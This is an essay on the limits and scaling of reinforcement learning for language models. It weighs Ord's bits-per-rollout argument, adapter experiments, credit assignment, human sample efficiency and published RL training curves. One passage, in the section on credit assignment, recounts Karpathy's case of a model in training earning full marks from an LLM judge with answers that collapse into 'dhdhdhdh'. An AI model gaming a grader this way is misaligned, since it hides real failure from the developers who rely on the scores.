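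Experiments with adapters are a better test. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that modifies a model while the original ones stay fixed. Schulman's team trained Llama-3.1-8B by RL on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter of the standard type, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training all 8 billion. When the team used RL to train a Qwen model on a larger and harder set of problems, adapters again did as well as full training. The team predicted that a small adapter could also reproduce R1-Zero's results. When the team trained models to imitate example answers instead, small adapters fell behind full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

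Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They built updates out of fixed random matrices, so training had to set only a handful of numbers. With 13 adjustable parameters (26 bytes), RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate example solutions reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and imitation 84%.

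The baseline is uncertain, because the same paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another group's measurements. With that baseline, the GSM8K gain would be much smaller. The results on harder problems are more persuasive. Across six maths tests, training 13 parameters (208 bits) raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training the entire model, which raised it to 55.2%.

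This strongly supports the idea that a few well-aimed bits can improve a model a great deal. Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in maths, so it isn't clear that other skills could be learned with so few parameters.

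Millidge accepts that RL still provides few bits, so he thinks it can move a model only a short distance from where it started, though in a very precise direction. It cannot teach language from scratch, for example. Early RL systems that learned Atari games had to learn everything from the reward, and they needed enormous amounts of play. A language model gets most of what it needs from pretraining. But ordinary text may contain too few examples of a new kind of task, such as working as an agent, which is why mid-training has become so important. Mid-training raises the success rate enough for rewards to be informative, and it reduces the distance that RL has to cover.

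Millidge notes that a small change in parameters can still produce a large change in behaviour. He calls his account speculative, and he has not measured the signal and noise it depends on. It fits the adapter experiments well, but so would a simpler account in which RL mostly teaches models to reason for longer. Counting bits can't show whether RL also creates new abilities.

### Getting more from each rollout

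Developers can also change the reward to give partial credit, as Ord suggests. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although he doubts a model could use more than a few of them.

A model may learn more from a reward that carries even a little more information than pass or fail. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares two rewards for training a model to write programs that a checker can prove correct. The binary reward gave a program 1 if the checker proved it correct and 0 otherwise. The graded reward also scored failed programs by how many of the required conditions the checker could prove. The training was otherwise the same. On writing code, the model reached 71.0% with the binary reward and 93.5% with the graded one. On repairing the annotations that the checker relies on, the scores were 75.2% and 76.7%.

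The paper attributes the advantage to groups in which every rollout fails, because a graded reward still ranks the attempts. The benefit should therefore be largest where success is rare, which probably explains why it was so much smaller for repair. But some tasks cannot be divided into conditions that a program can check, and Patel notes that DeepSeek had trouble finding good intermediate rewards for reasoning.

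Error messages are another source of information. When a program crashes, the message often identifies which line failed and why, but ordinary RL reduces this to a reward of zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the model rereads its attempt alongside the feedback, and the training program uses its better-informed predictions as targets for every token. On scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming, the method reached higher final accuracy than strong versions of ordinary RL and needed fewer attempts. It helped even when the only feedback was a score, because a successful attempt could serve as feedback on a failed one.

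A training method can also make better use of the same single bit from the grader. Standard GRPO treats every token in a rollout alike. The method in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) compares the model's token probabilities with and without knowledge of how the attempt turned out, and gives more weight to tokens where the two differ, so less of the training signal goes to irrelevant tokens. It needs only one rollout per problem, compared with eight for the baseline in the paper's efficiency comparison.

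These methods weaken Ord's argument as a forecast, because he calculated the limits of one way of doing RL, but they don't eliminate the problem. If a task takes a million tokens, even 100 bits of feedback is only 0.0001 bits per token, the same as a right-or-wrong reward for a 10,000-token rollout.

### A higher price or a flatter curve

Ord has also used the information argument to help explain his estimate that scores rise slowly with RL. In his paper on RL scaling, Ord writes that the poor returns fit with RL's receiving "less than a ten-thousandth as much information" per FLOP as pretraining. In the online discussion of that work, a reader pointed out a mistake in this reasoning. Suppose the score rises log-linearly with computing power C, and RL needs c times as much computing power as an efficient method to learn the same amount:

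$$\text{score} = a + b \log_{10}\left(\frac{C}{c}\right) = a + b \log_{10} C - b \log_{10} c$$

The inefficiency c appears only in the last term, which is constant, so it shifts the whole curve to the right without changing the slope b. If c is 10,000, reaching any given score takes 10,000 times as much compute, but each further tenfold increase still adds the same number of points. The slope would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

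One reader thought gains from RL could slow in a few ways. Rewards become less informative as accuracy approaches 100%, though harder problems can offset this. The model may also overfit its training tasks and improve less on the test. Overfitting should ease as developers spend more on varied tasks, which they had less reason to do while computing power for RL was cheap. The clearest problem is that rollouts get longer.

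Ord accepted the correction. He said he had meant to suggest a loose connection between two large effects, and agreed that the information argument had the wrong shape to explain all of the slope. But he thought longer rollouts could explain part of it. During R1-Zero's training, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 updates, roughly in a straight line. If length is proportional to the number of updates n, then the total computing power is proportional to n². A hundredfold increase in computing power buys only ten times as many updates. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of updates, then

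$$\log n = \tfrac{1}{2} \log C$$

and the slope is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. More generally, if length grows as nᵏ, the slope is divided by k + 1.

The effect was a little smaller for R1-Zero because its responses did not start at zero length. By Ord's figures, going from 800 to 8,000 updates took about 51 times as many tokens in total, not 100 times as many, which divides the slope by about 1.7. The effect was weaker early in training, while responses were still short.

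Longer rollouts can therefore explain some of the flattening but probably not all of it. Ord estimates that RL needs about three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain. The reader guessed that the true factor was between 1.5 and 2, and lower if developers control the length of rollouts. But limiting length could hold back performance, since longer reasoning is part of what makes the models better. Limiting it also becomes harder as developers move to longer tasks. When Ord wrote his essay, the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. If rollouts grow at the same rate and still earn a single reward, the information per token halves over the same period.

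### What a count of bits can predict

The number of bits a model receives in training limits how many independent things it can learn. A random ten-digit number contains about 33 bits. A model can learn it from a single line of text, but with right-or-wrong rewards it would have to guess the number, with a one in 10 billion chance on each try. RL is therefore a very poor way to teach large numbers of arbitrary facts. It is better suited to strengthening habits the model already has. For example, if a model sometimes checks an answer before giving it, a small amount of feedback can make it do so regularly, which may help with thousands of different problems.

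Ord suggests that RL succeeds despite providing so few bits of information because it makes models very capable in the areas developers train on but adds little outside them. He recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at one game, but that learning one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. As RL takes over from pretraining, he expects fewer surprise abilities like those users discovered in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

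Millidge also expects uneven abilities, but for a different reason. He thinks models improve at the tasks that developers reward, and that pretraining seems to generalize further only because its text covers so much. If he is right, developers could make models' abilities broader by rewarding more kinds of tasks. Ord's prediction may be right, but it doesn't follow from the number of bits, because a single bit can affect behaviour on one task or many.

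The bit count also can't be converted into a gain in test scores. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME from at most 5.3 million bits. Another 5.3 million could add no more than 22 points, because the maximum score is 100, and the information argument gives no way to predict whether the gain would be 20 points or 2.

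## The comparison with human learning

People learn new skills from far less practice than language models need. Some researchers take this as evidence that RL scaling is the wrong kind of progress. They doubt that any amount of RL on prepared tasks will produce a system that learns as people do, whereas Ord objects to how much compute each gain takes.

### Learning from experience

Sutton set out his case to Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview. He thinks of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In his view, a learner acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life, with no separate training stage. A language model learns in pretraining what a person would say in a given situation, but gets no feedback on whether that was a good thing to say. Sutton concludes that pretraining gives the model no goal, and that without one there is no right or wrong for it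 to learn.

Patel replied that RL supplies the goal, and that it can build on the answers pretraining already lets the model get right. Sutton disagreed. He allowed that a model trained on maths problems has, in some sense, the goal of finding a proof, but he regards maths as closer to computation, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned by acting. This part of his case is weak, because a model trained by RL on coding does learn from consequences, such as whether its program runs or crashes. His objection applies much better to pretraining than to RL.

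Sutton also argues that, historically, methods that build in human knowledge have tended to do well at first and then lose to methods that learn from experience and computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which was first trained on them. He expects methods that learn from experience to overtake language models too.

Karpathy's experience suggests that reinforcement learning from scratch works poorly when rewards are rare. At OpenAI, he worked on an early agent that tried to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that such an agent stumbles around and almost never earns a reward, so it learns nothing. He now thinks the project needed a language model first. AlphaZero could do without human knowledge because one side wins every game of Go, even between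 beginners, but few real tasks reward beginners so reliably.

Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is harder to answer. An employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients, colleagues and habits, and no developer can put all of that into a model in advance. Sutton also says that nothing in gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, favors solutions that generalize to new situations. When models do generalize well, he credits researchers who tinkered until they did. Even if he is right, developers still get models to generalize, though it takes work.

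He and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. According to Sequoia Capital, they are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Whether his alternative scales better will remain unclear until they have a working system.

### One mark for a whole attempt

RL credits every token in a successful attempt, including wrong turns, and Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and that after finding a solution, they would review it to work out which parts had gone well. He thinks people use RL mainly for motor skills, such as throwing, and hardly at all for solving problems.

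Karpathy explained that scoring each step, the seemingly obvious remedy, is difficult because partial credit is hard to automate and a language model used as a judge can be fooled. In one case, the judge gave 100% to answers that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", so the model in training suddenly appeared to have solved maths completely. A developer can teach the judge to reject that string, but there are always others that fool it. Karpathy guessed that training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

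Karpathy described another problem with having models review their own work. He said that a model asked to reflect on the same book chapter ten times gives nearly the same reflection each time, and that a model trained on too much of its own output gets worse.

Sutton prefers a value function, a learned prediction of how things will turn out. When a chess player captures a piece, the predicted chance of winning goes up, and that rise rewards the move immediately. PPO's second model, the critic, has a similar purpose, while GRPO has no critic. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, on tasks ranging from simulated control problems to maths and long jobs in a computer terminal. PPO generally did better when each update used few rollouts. With more rollouts per update, GRPO caught up, and it often overtook versions of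 PPO that relied heavily on the critic's predictions. GRPO needed more rollouts to catch up on longer and more complex tasks.

Crude credit assignment therefore seems to increase the compute needed for learning without preventing it. The increase could still be a serious problem for long tasks, where each rollout already takes a lot of compute.

Karpathy does not claim that RL has stopped working, and he expects perhaps three to five more major improvements in algorithms. In a year-end review that the blogger Willison (2025) quoted, he described RL with verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training and said it leads models to develop strategies that look like reasoning. In a later post, also on Willison's blog, he attributed coding agents' "dramatic strides" partly to their verifiable rewards.

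### Patel's dilemma

By late 2025, developers were buying RL environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that there was no point in teaching models each skill beforehand if they would soon learn on the job, and that human-like AI was not near if they wouldn't. He quoted Millidge, who compared the work to expert systems, in which programmers tried to write specialists' knowledge directly into software. The effort that went into these environments had made Millidge expect slightly slower progress.

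Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will build a training pipeline for every small task that a human worker can just pick up.

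He also used robotics as an example. People quickly learn to operate existing robots by remote control, so he thinks the hardware is good enough and the missing part is a capable learner. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to improve the way language models do, through large-scale imitation followed by RL in simulation. Both could be right, since a robot may become useful without learning as efficiently as a person.

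Patel considered the reply that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then invent a better way to learn. He pointed out that such a researcher would not need to be good at PowerPoint, and he found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades.

Another reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at work. Patel accepted this for browsers and terminals, which weakens his dilemma, because a developer could expect models to learn on the job soon and still want them to arrive knowing how to use a browser. The other half of the dilemma is stronger, but it is about human-like AI, and Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having achieved that.

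When Patel raised this problem with Amodei in February 2026, Amodei rejected the premise. He said Anthropic wants variety in its environments and does not try to cover every skill, just as pretraining does not cover every possible sentence. He credits variety for the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2. He remembered giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, a task it had never seen in that form. On this view, an Excel environment is a sample of office work, and training on it should also help the model with other software.

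The analogy is reasonable, and variety may have the same effect in RL as it did in pretraining, but it will be harder to obtain. The web already contained text on nearly every subject, and OpenAI only had to collect it. Someone has to build each RL environment, and so far most of them cover tasks that are easy to grade.

### How much more data models need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap "close to a million fold".

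That is near the upper end of his own range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 74,000 times the human figure. The human figure is also rough. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear 105 million words in four years. It calls that rate, which is three times Patel's, "ludicrously high", but a factor of three makes little difference to a gap this large.

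Amodei's explanation is that evolution has already given the human brain much of its structure, while a model begins as random numbers. He therefore places pretraining and RL somewhere between human evolution and learning within a lifetime.

Patel answers that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. That is too little to store the brain's individual connections, so he thinks evolution mostly found good rules for learning. Karpathy largely agrees, but points out that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must encode some abilities. Patel's argument shows that the brain is not literally pretrained. The comparison is still unfair, though, because evolution tested those learning rules on vast numbers of animals, and the 200 million tokens do not include any of that testing.

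He has a better argument about what happens after pretraining. A trained programmer does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model still needs large numbers of expert examples and practice tasks for each new skill, and evolution cannot explain this difference.

Counting sight and sound would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel doubts that this sensory data explains the gap, because people who are blind or deaf receive much less of it and are no less intelligent.

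Larger models need less data, so scale might seem to offer a way out. Patel tested this with the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which predicts the pretraining loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides its computing power between N and D in the best way, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would eliminate the parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the loss. The amount of data needed would then fall by a factor of

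$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to 10, so more parameters alone cannot close a gap of 50,000 or more. But the formula describes one way of pretraining, and better methods can change it. It also has no term for RL.

Amodei concedes that sample efficiency poses "a genuine puzzle" and says he does not know the full answer. He guesses that it doesn't matter, because a trained model learns quickly from its context, the text it can draw on while answering. He places this in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning. With a context of a million tokens, a model could take in a great deal about a job without any change to its parameters.

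### What inefficient learning limits

A developer pays to train a skill once, and every copy of the model then has it. If the training costs $100 million, it works out to 10 cents per use if customers use the skill a billion times, but $100,000 per use if they use it 1,000 times. Patel accepts this reasoning and thinks AI companies can be extremely inefficient in training and still make money. Inefficiency matters much more for rare skills, like reading one laboratory's slides, than for common ones, like writing software.

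Some skills are hard to train no matter how much a developer spends. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (also June 2026), Patel asked why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through. Part of his answer is that RL needs tasks a model can repeat. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have an agent work on each copy, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers get around this by building replicas of websites, and better coding models should make that cheaper.

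Nobody can build a faithful replica of an election, a court case or a new business. The result may take years, and the same situation can't be rerun with one decision changed. A model can become good at such work only if skills from other tasks carry over or it learns from very few attempts. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether RL generalizes that well.

This is the most important limit from the comparison with people. It restricts which tasks RL can reach directly, but it gives no reason to think the next tenfold increase in RL on coding will achieve less than the last one did.

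Computing power can also sometimes make up for scarce experience. Patel describes EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours to practise. It simulates dozens of steps for every step it takes in the real game. He suggests that language models could likewise build their own practice environments, but he considers this speculative because the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

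Long contexts also require a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of context. At that rate, a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes for a single user. Newer designs need less, but he doubts that a context can keep growing for as long as a person stays in a job. He wants models to transfer what they learn at work into their parameters.

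His proposal also gives RL a more useful role than his dilemma did. RL on prepared tasks would make a model competent enough to start working, and the model would then learn from its work. A developer could therefore sensibly invest in both RL environments and learning on the job. Like O'Neill, he sees an advantage in RL's small updates.

### The September 2026 discussion

Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill work outside the largest developers and could talk fairly freely. Patel asked them for the most likely technical reason superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge answered, much as the skeptics fear, that models might excel at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment and still fail to cope with the real world. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalizes in practice.

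Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after about a month. He thought the cycle might repeat more often than expected, because weak judgment in a few areas holds back the rest of a model's work. O'Neill was unsure how far the current combination of pretraining and RL is from the best learner a chip could run. If the gap is large, progress may depend on an invention that current models cannot make.

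They also tried to explain why RL had worked so well. According to 张, Millidge said that mid-training takes a model about 80% of the way to its performance after RL. O'Neill said that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, and that many such jumps average out to a smooth curve. If so, a low success rate is poor evidence that RL cannot teach a task. O'Neill also thought that skill at short tasks carries over to longer ones, which Patel had doubted in June.

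Schulman recalled a feeling in OpenAI's early days that next-token prediction would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts of the text would be lost in the noise. That turned out to be wrong. He said the most important advances have often come from generalization that nobody had good reason to expect, including generalization from tasks that are easy to verify to tasks that are harder to verify. His example should make people wary of ruling out further gains on principle. It also means that Amodei's expectation of broad generalization needs experimental evidence, since theory does not guarantee it.

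Learning on the job remained unsolved. O'Neill said Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model about every five hours and releases it if it has improved. That works for one product with many users. But when developers make hundreds of small updates for a single company, he said, models trained by imitation or distillation begin to lose their general abilities. This is a problem for Patel's proposal, which relies on a form of distillation. Sutton considers such forgetting "totally curable".

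None of the three expected these problems to hold AI back for long. Asked when AI would surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer, Schulman said three to four years, Millidge about five, and O'Neill five to ten. Millidge added that some specialised fields would take longer because nobody would have used the computing power to teach them to AI, even though it could in theory learn them.

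## What developers' published training curves show

Training curves directly record test scores, which can't be predicted from a count of bits. Few developers publish these curves for their leading models, so both sides of the dispute cite the same handful of charts, most of them from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts plotting the model's accuracy on AIME against computing power. The left chart follows the model through training as OpenAI used more computing power for RL. The right chart shows its accuracy when it used more computing power to think about each problem. Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line in both, and OpenAI wrote that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more computing power of either kind.

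AIME has 15 problems, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. The charts use pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74%.

Both charts plot computing power on a logarithmic axis that OpenAI left unnumbered. Ord could still tell that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase. OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers, and Ord cites it as confirmation in his revised paper. Neither version gives absolute amounts, so readers can't tell from the charts how large o1's RL stage was.

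In April 2025, OpenAI showed a third chart in its launch video for o3. It shows o1's RL training over three tenfold increases in computing power and o3's over a fourth, with scores from a different version of AIME. The presenters didn't say which computing power the axis counted. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it was most likely only RL, because the earliest o1 point scores about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's computing power. A model with so little total training would be very unlikely to score that high.

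### Ord's comparison of RL with longer thinking

In October 2025, Ord used these charts to compare what RL and longer thinking achieve for the same increase in computing power. The first three columns of the table give his readings, and the last two follow from them.

| Chart | Rise in AIME score | Increase in computing power | Points per tenfold increase | Odds of success multiply per tenfold increase by |
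|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| o1, longer thinking | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 4.0 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | 2.1 |

Ord describes the RL line as almost exactly half as steep as the line for longer thinking, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in computing power for the same gain. Raising o1's score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the computing power with longer thinking, and at half the slope it would take 10,000 times with RL.

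Taken literally, the points give a smaller number. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL, a rise of 60 points takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much RL. But points are a poor measure near 0 and 100, where progress slows. Odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are a better measure. A score of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 80% means odds of 4. On the usual kind of S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the odds by the same factor.

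By that measure, Ord's factor of two is probably a fair description of these three charts. A tenfold increase in RL doubles the odds, while a tenfold increase in thinking quadruples them, so it takes two tenfold increases in RL to match one in thinking. The o3 chart covers a range a hundred times as wide as the o1 chart and gives nearly the same result.

It is less clear that longer thinking always improves scores more than RL does for the same proportional increase in compute. Ord found the same climb from 20% to 80% for a hundredfold increase in other cases, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a similar maths test and several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, but he also notes that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly. In OpenAI's own announcement, o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 93% when it made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a learned scoring function ranked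 them. That multiplies the odds by only about 1.7 for each tenfold increase in attempts, which is less than RL achieved.

Ord then compared different models at equal numbers of reasoning tokens. If 10,000 times more RL improves scores as much as using 100 times more reasoning tokens, then 10 times more RL should improve them as much as using about 3 times more. He found roughly this for o1 and o3, with o1 needing about three times as many tokens to reach the same score.

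Ord found a similar gap between o3 and its successor GPT-5 on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap would fit a further tenfold increase in RL, but Ord infers that increase from the gap itself and has no figure from OpenAI. A gap of any size would fit some assumed increase, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little evidence.

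### Why both sides cite the same line

At 15.5 points per tenfold increase, one more AIME point requires about 16% more total RL computing power. That percentage is constant along the line, which is good news for the developers. The method still worked at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the computing power, and nothing in the charts suggests that it was about to stop.

Skeptics object that each additional point requires 16% more spending, so points cost more as the total grows. The next point would cost $160,000 for a developer that has spent $1 million on RL, and $160 million for one that has spent $1 billion. Ord makes the same objection to the o1 charts in an earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, and calls their logarithmic cost axis very unusual.

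A logarithmic axis is standard in research on AI scaling because pretraining, like RL, requires multiplying the budget to keep improving. Epoch AI finds OpenAI's RL curves fairly similar to the classic ones for pretraining. Developers paid for many tenfold increases in pretraining even though each reduced loss only modestly. The need for such increases is therefore not a weakness specific to RL.

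o1 and o3 were also a favorable case for RL because spending on it started very low. In an illustration by Ord, RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, so the tenfold increase would have raised the total cost of training by only about 9%. Plotted against total computing power, the same results would look like a spectacular success. The line would flatten once RL became a large part of the total, even if each tenfold increase in RL achieved as much as before.

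### The estimate of a millionfold increase

Ord estimates that RL would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to improve a model as much as the step from one GPT generation to the next. OpenAI's charts support only part of this estimate.

| Part of the estimate | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RL compared with longer thinking | RL needs twice as many tenfold increases | Measured from OpenAI's charts, on AIME |
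| Longer thinking compared with more training | 1,000 times more thinking is worth 100 times more training | Estimated in work that predates reasoning models |
| Pretraining for one GPT generation | About 100 times more than the last | Rough average over GPT-1 to GPT-4 |
| RL for a gain of that size | 1,000,000 times more | Guess that combines the other three values |

The exchange rate between thinking and training comes from two sources. One is Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), and the other is a 2023 analysis for Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Neither could have included o1. Ord applies their rate to a GPT generation and then doubles the number of tenfold increases:

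$$100\times \text{ pretraining} \approx 10^3 \text{ times more thinking} \approx 10^{3 \times 2} = 10^6 \text{ times more RL}$$

Ord calls the result "an educated guess". Small errors change it greatly because they affect the exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as longer thinking, instead of twice as many, the estimate would be about 32,000 times more RL, and if it needed the same number, the estimate would be 1,000 times. The reader who corrected Ord's information argument guessed that the gap between RL and pretraining is smaller, in which case a GPT-sized gain would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL.

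The calculation also assumes that RL and pretraining improve the same thing. A new GPT generation got better at almost everything, while the only measured part of the estimate is for contest maths. A millionfold increase in RL on maths might never improve a model that broadly. But another reader pointed out that RL can teach skills that ordinary text hardly covers, such as working with particular tools. Developers could not teach those skills more cheaply through pretraining.

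Ord illustrates a millionfold increase with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. xAI would have to replace every chip with five data centers the size of the existing one and use five years of the world's electricity. He concludes that further RL scaling is unlikely to give even one GPT-sized gain.

His forecast for the near future is milder and doesn't depend on the figure of a million. In October 2025, he thought another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning ability before cheap scaling ended. In the revised paper, written in November, he allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL.

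### How far the charts can be trusted

The slope comes from one test, AIME, which has little room left for improvement. OpenAI reports that o3 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025 with access to a Python interpreter, though scores with tools aren't comparable with scores without them. Measuring progress in odds corrects for the 100% limit in the middle of the range, but not near the top, where a single ambiguous or unusually hard problem can decide the result. AIME also suits RL well, since every answer is a whole number that a program can check. The slope might be quite different for legal work or scientific research.

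The o3 chart has a logarithmic axis, which has no zero, so it has to begin after some training has taken place. It begins at 26%, about twice GPT-4o's score, although the two scores come from different versions of AIME. Some of the RL gains that took the least compute may therefore have come before the chart begins. Mid-training could also explain the high starting score. In either case, the chart leaves out part of what it took to turn an ordinary language model into o3, possibly the part that improved the model most for the compute used.

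The o3 chart also combines two models, o1 and o3. o3 came later and may have had a better base model, better training problems or a better algorithm. If so, some of the rise at the end of the line came from those improvements rather than from more computing power, and Ord's estimate would overstate how much RL improves with more computing power.

All three charts come from OpenAI. Ord acknowledges that he can't verify the trend at other companies because developers treat such curves as confidential. He reasons that other companies' models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them is likely to be scaling notably better. This is weak evidence, because two companies can build equally good models with very different combinations of pretraining, data and RL.

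Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agrees that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, and that more thinking is often more efficient than more RL on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But it would treat the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord read it from a few dots on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The version with relative numbers addresses part of this complaint, but the data is still scarce.

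Epoch AI's stronger objection is that o1 and o3 used early methods. RL was then a small part of the cost of training, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI thinks that better algorithms, and especially better and more varied tasks, have probably made the line steeper since. It cites an experiment in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests. (The next section examines this experiment, which also estimated ceilings.)

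If OpenAI could double its RL slope, it would match the slope for longer thinking, and the million in Ord's estimate would shrink to a thousand. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI has done so. The experiment used far less computing power than o1 or o3, and OpenAI may never have used anything as simple as GRPO, but the result does show that the slope depends on the training recipe. Epoch AI adds that developers have put much of their effort since o3 into extending RL beyond maths and code, which would not show up on an AIME chart.

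Its other argument is that the price of using a model falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Across many such cases, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

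This trend concerns the cost of running models, so it doesn't change Ord's slope, which concerns the cost of training them. It does weaken his conclusion that reliance on longer thinking will be a lasting burden. Epoch AI gives several reasons the trend could slow or look better than it is. For example, small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

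Some readers of Ord's essay objected to comparing RL with longer thinking at all. They argued that a developer has no reason to use RL for something its existing model could do by thinking longer. In their view, RL is meant to reach results that the older model would not reach with any amount of thinking, and a rate of exchange between the two can't measure that. Epoch AI also makes this point, and gives METR's longer software tasks as an example.

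Ord replied that the new results still depend on long reasoning, which adds a cost to every use, and he doubted that customers would pay enough to cover it. Many subscribers pay less than $1 a day, and he thought most people would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future, which allows one tenfold increase rather than three. His critic expected people to pay much more once models could complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord accepted that this might happen in some industries, perhaps including software.

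The objection is a good one for tasks that models previously couldn't do, but it is weaker for AIME, where longer thinking and RL both raised o1's score through the same range.

### Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1

*MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report on Microsoft AI's first reasoning model, has the most detailed training curves of 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI kept AI-generated text out of pretraining as far as it could and did not train the model on other companies' outputs. When RL began, the model had seen no examples of a reasoning model's work. Its progress is therefore unlikely to come from imitating a model that another developer had already trained with RL, a possibility that makes results from many smaller models harder to interpret.

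Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with RL and published test curves for two of them. To merge the specialists, it trained a single model to imitate their successful attempts, then gave that model a short final stage of RL. The scores below are for the finished model.

| RL run | Main training tasks | Tests on the published curves | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, maths and contest programming | More than 5 million problems | AIME 2025 | 97.0% |
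| | | LiveCodeBench v6 (the curve uses a hard subset) | 87.7% |
| Software and tool use | Up to 266,000 software environments and more than 130,000 artificial tool-use tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 73.5% |

The report describes these curves as log-linear climbs over "many thousands of steps". The AIME curve also appears in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), where it fluctuates but rises throughout, on a vertical axis from 20% to 100%.

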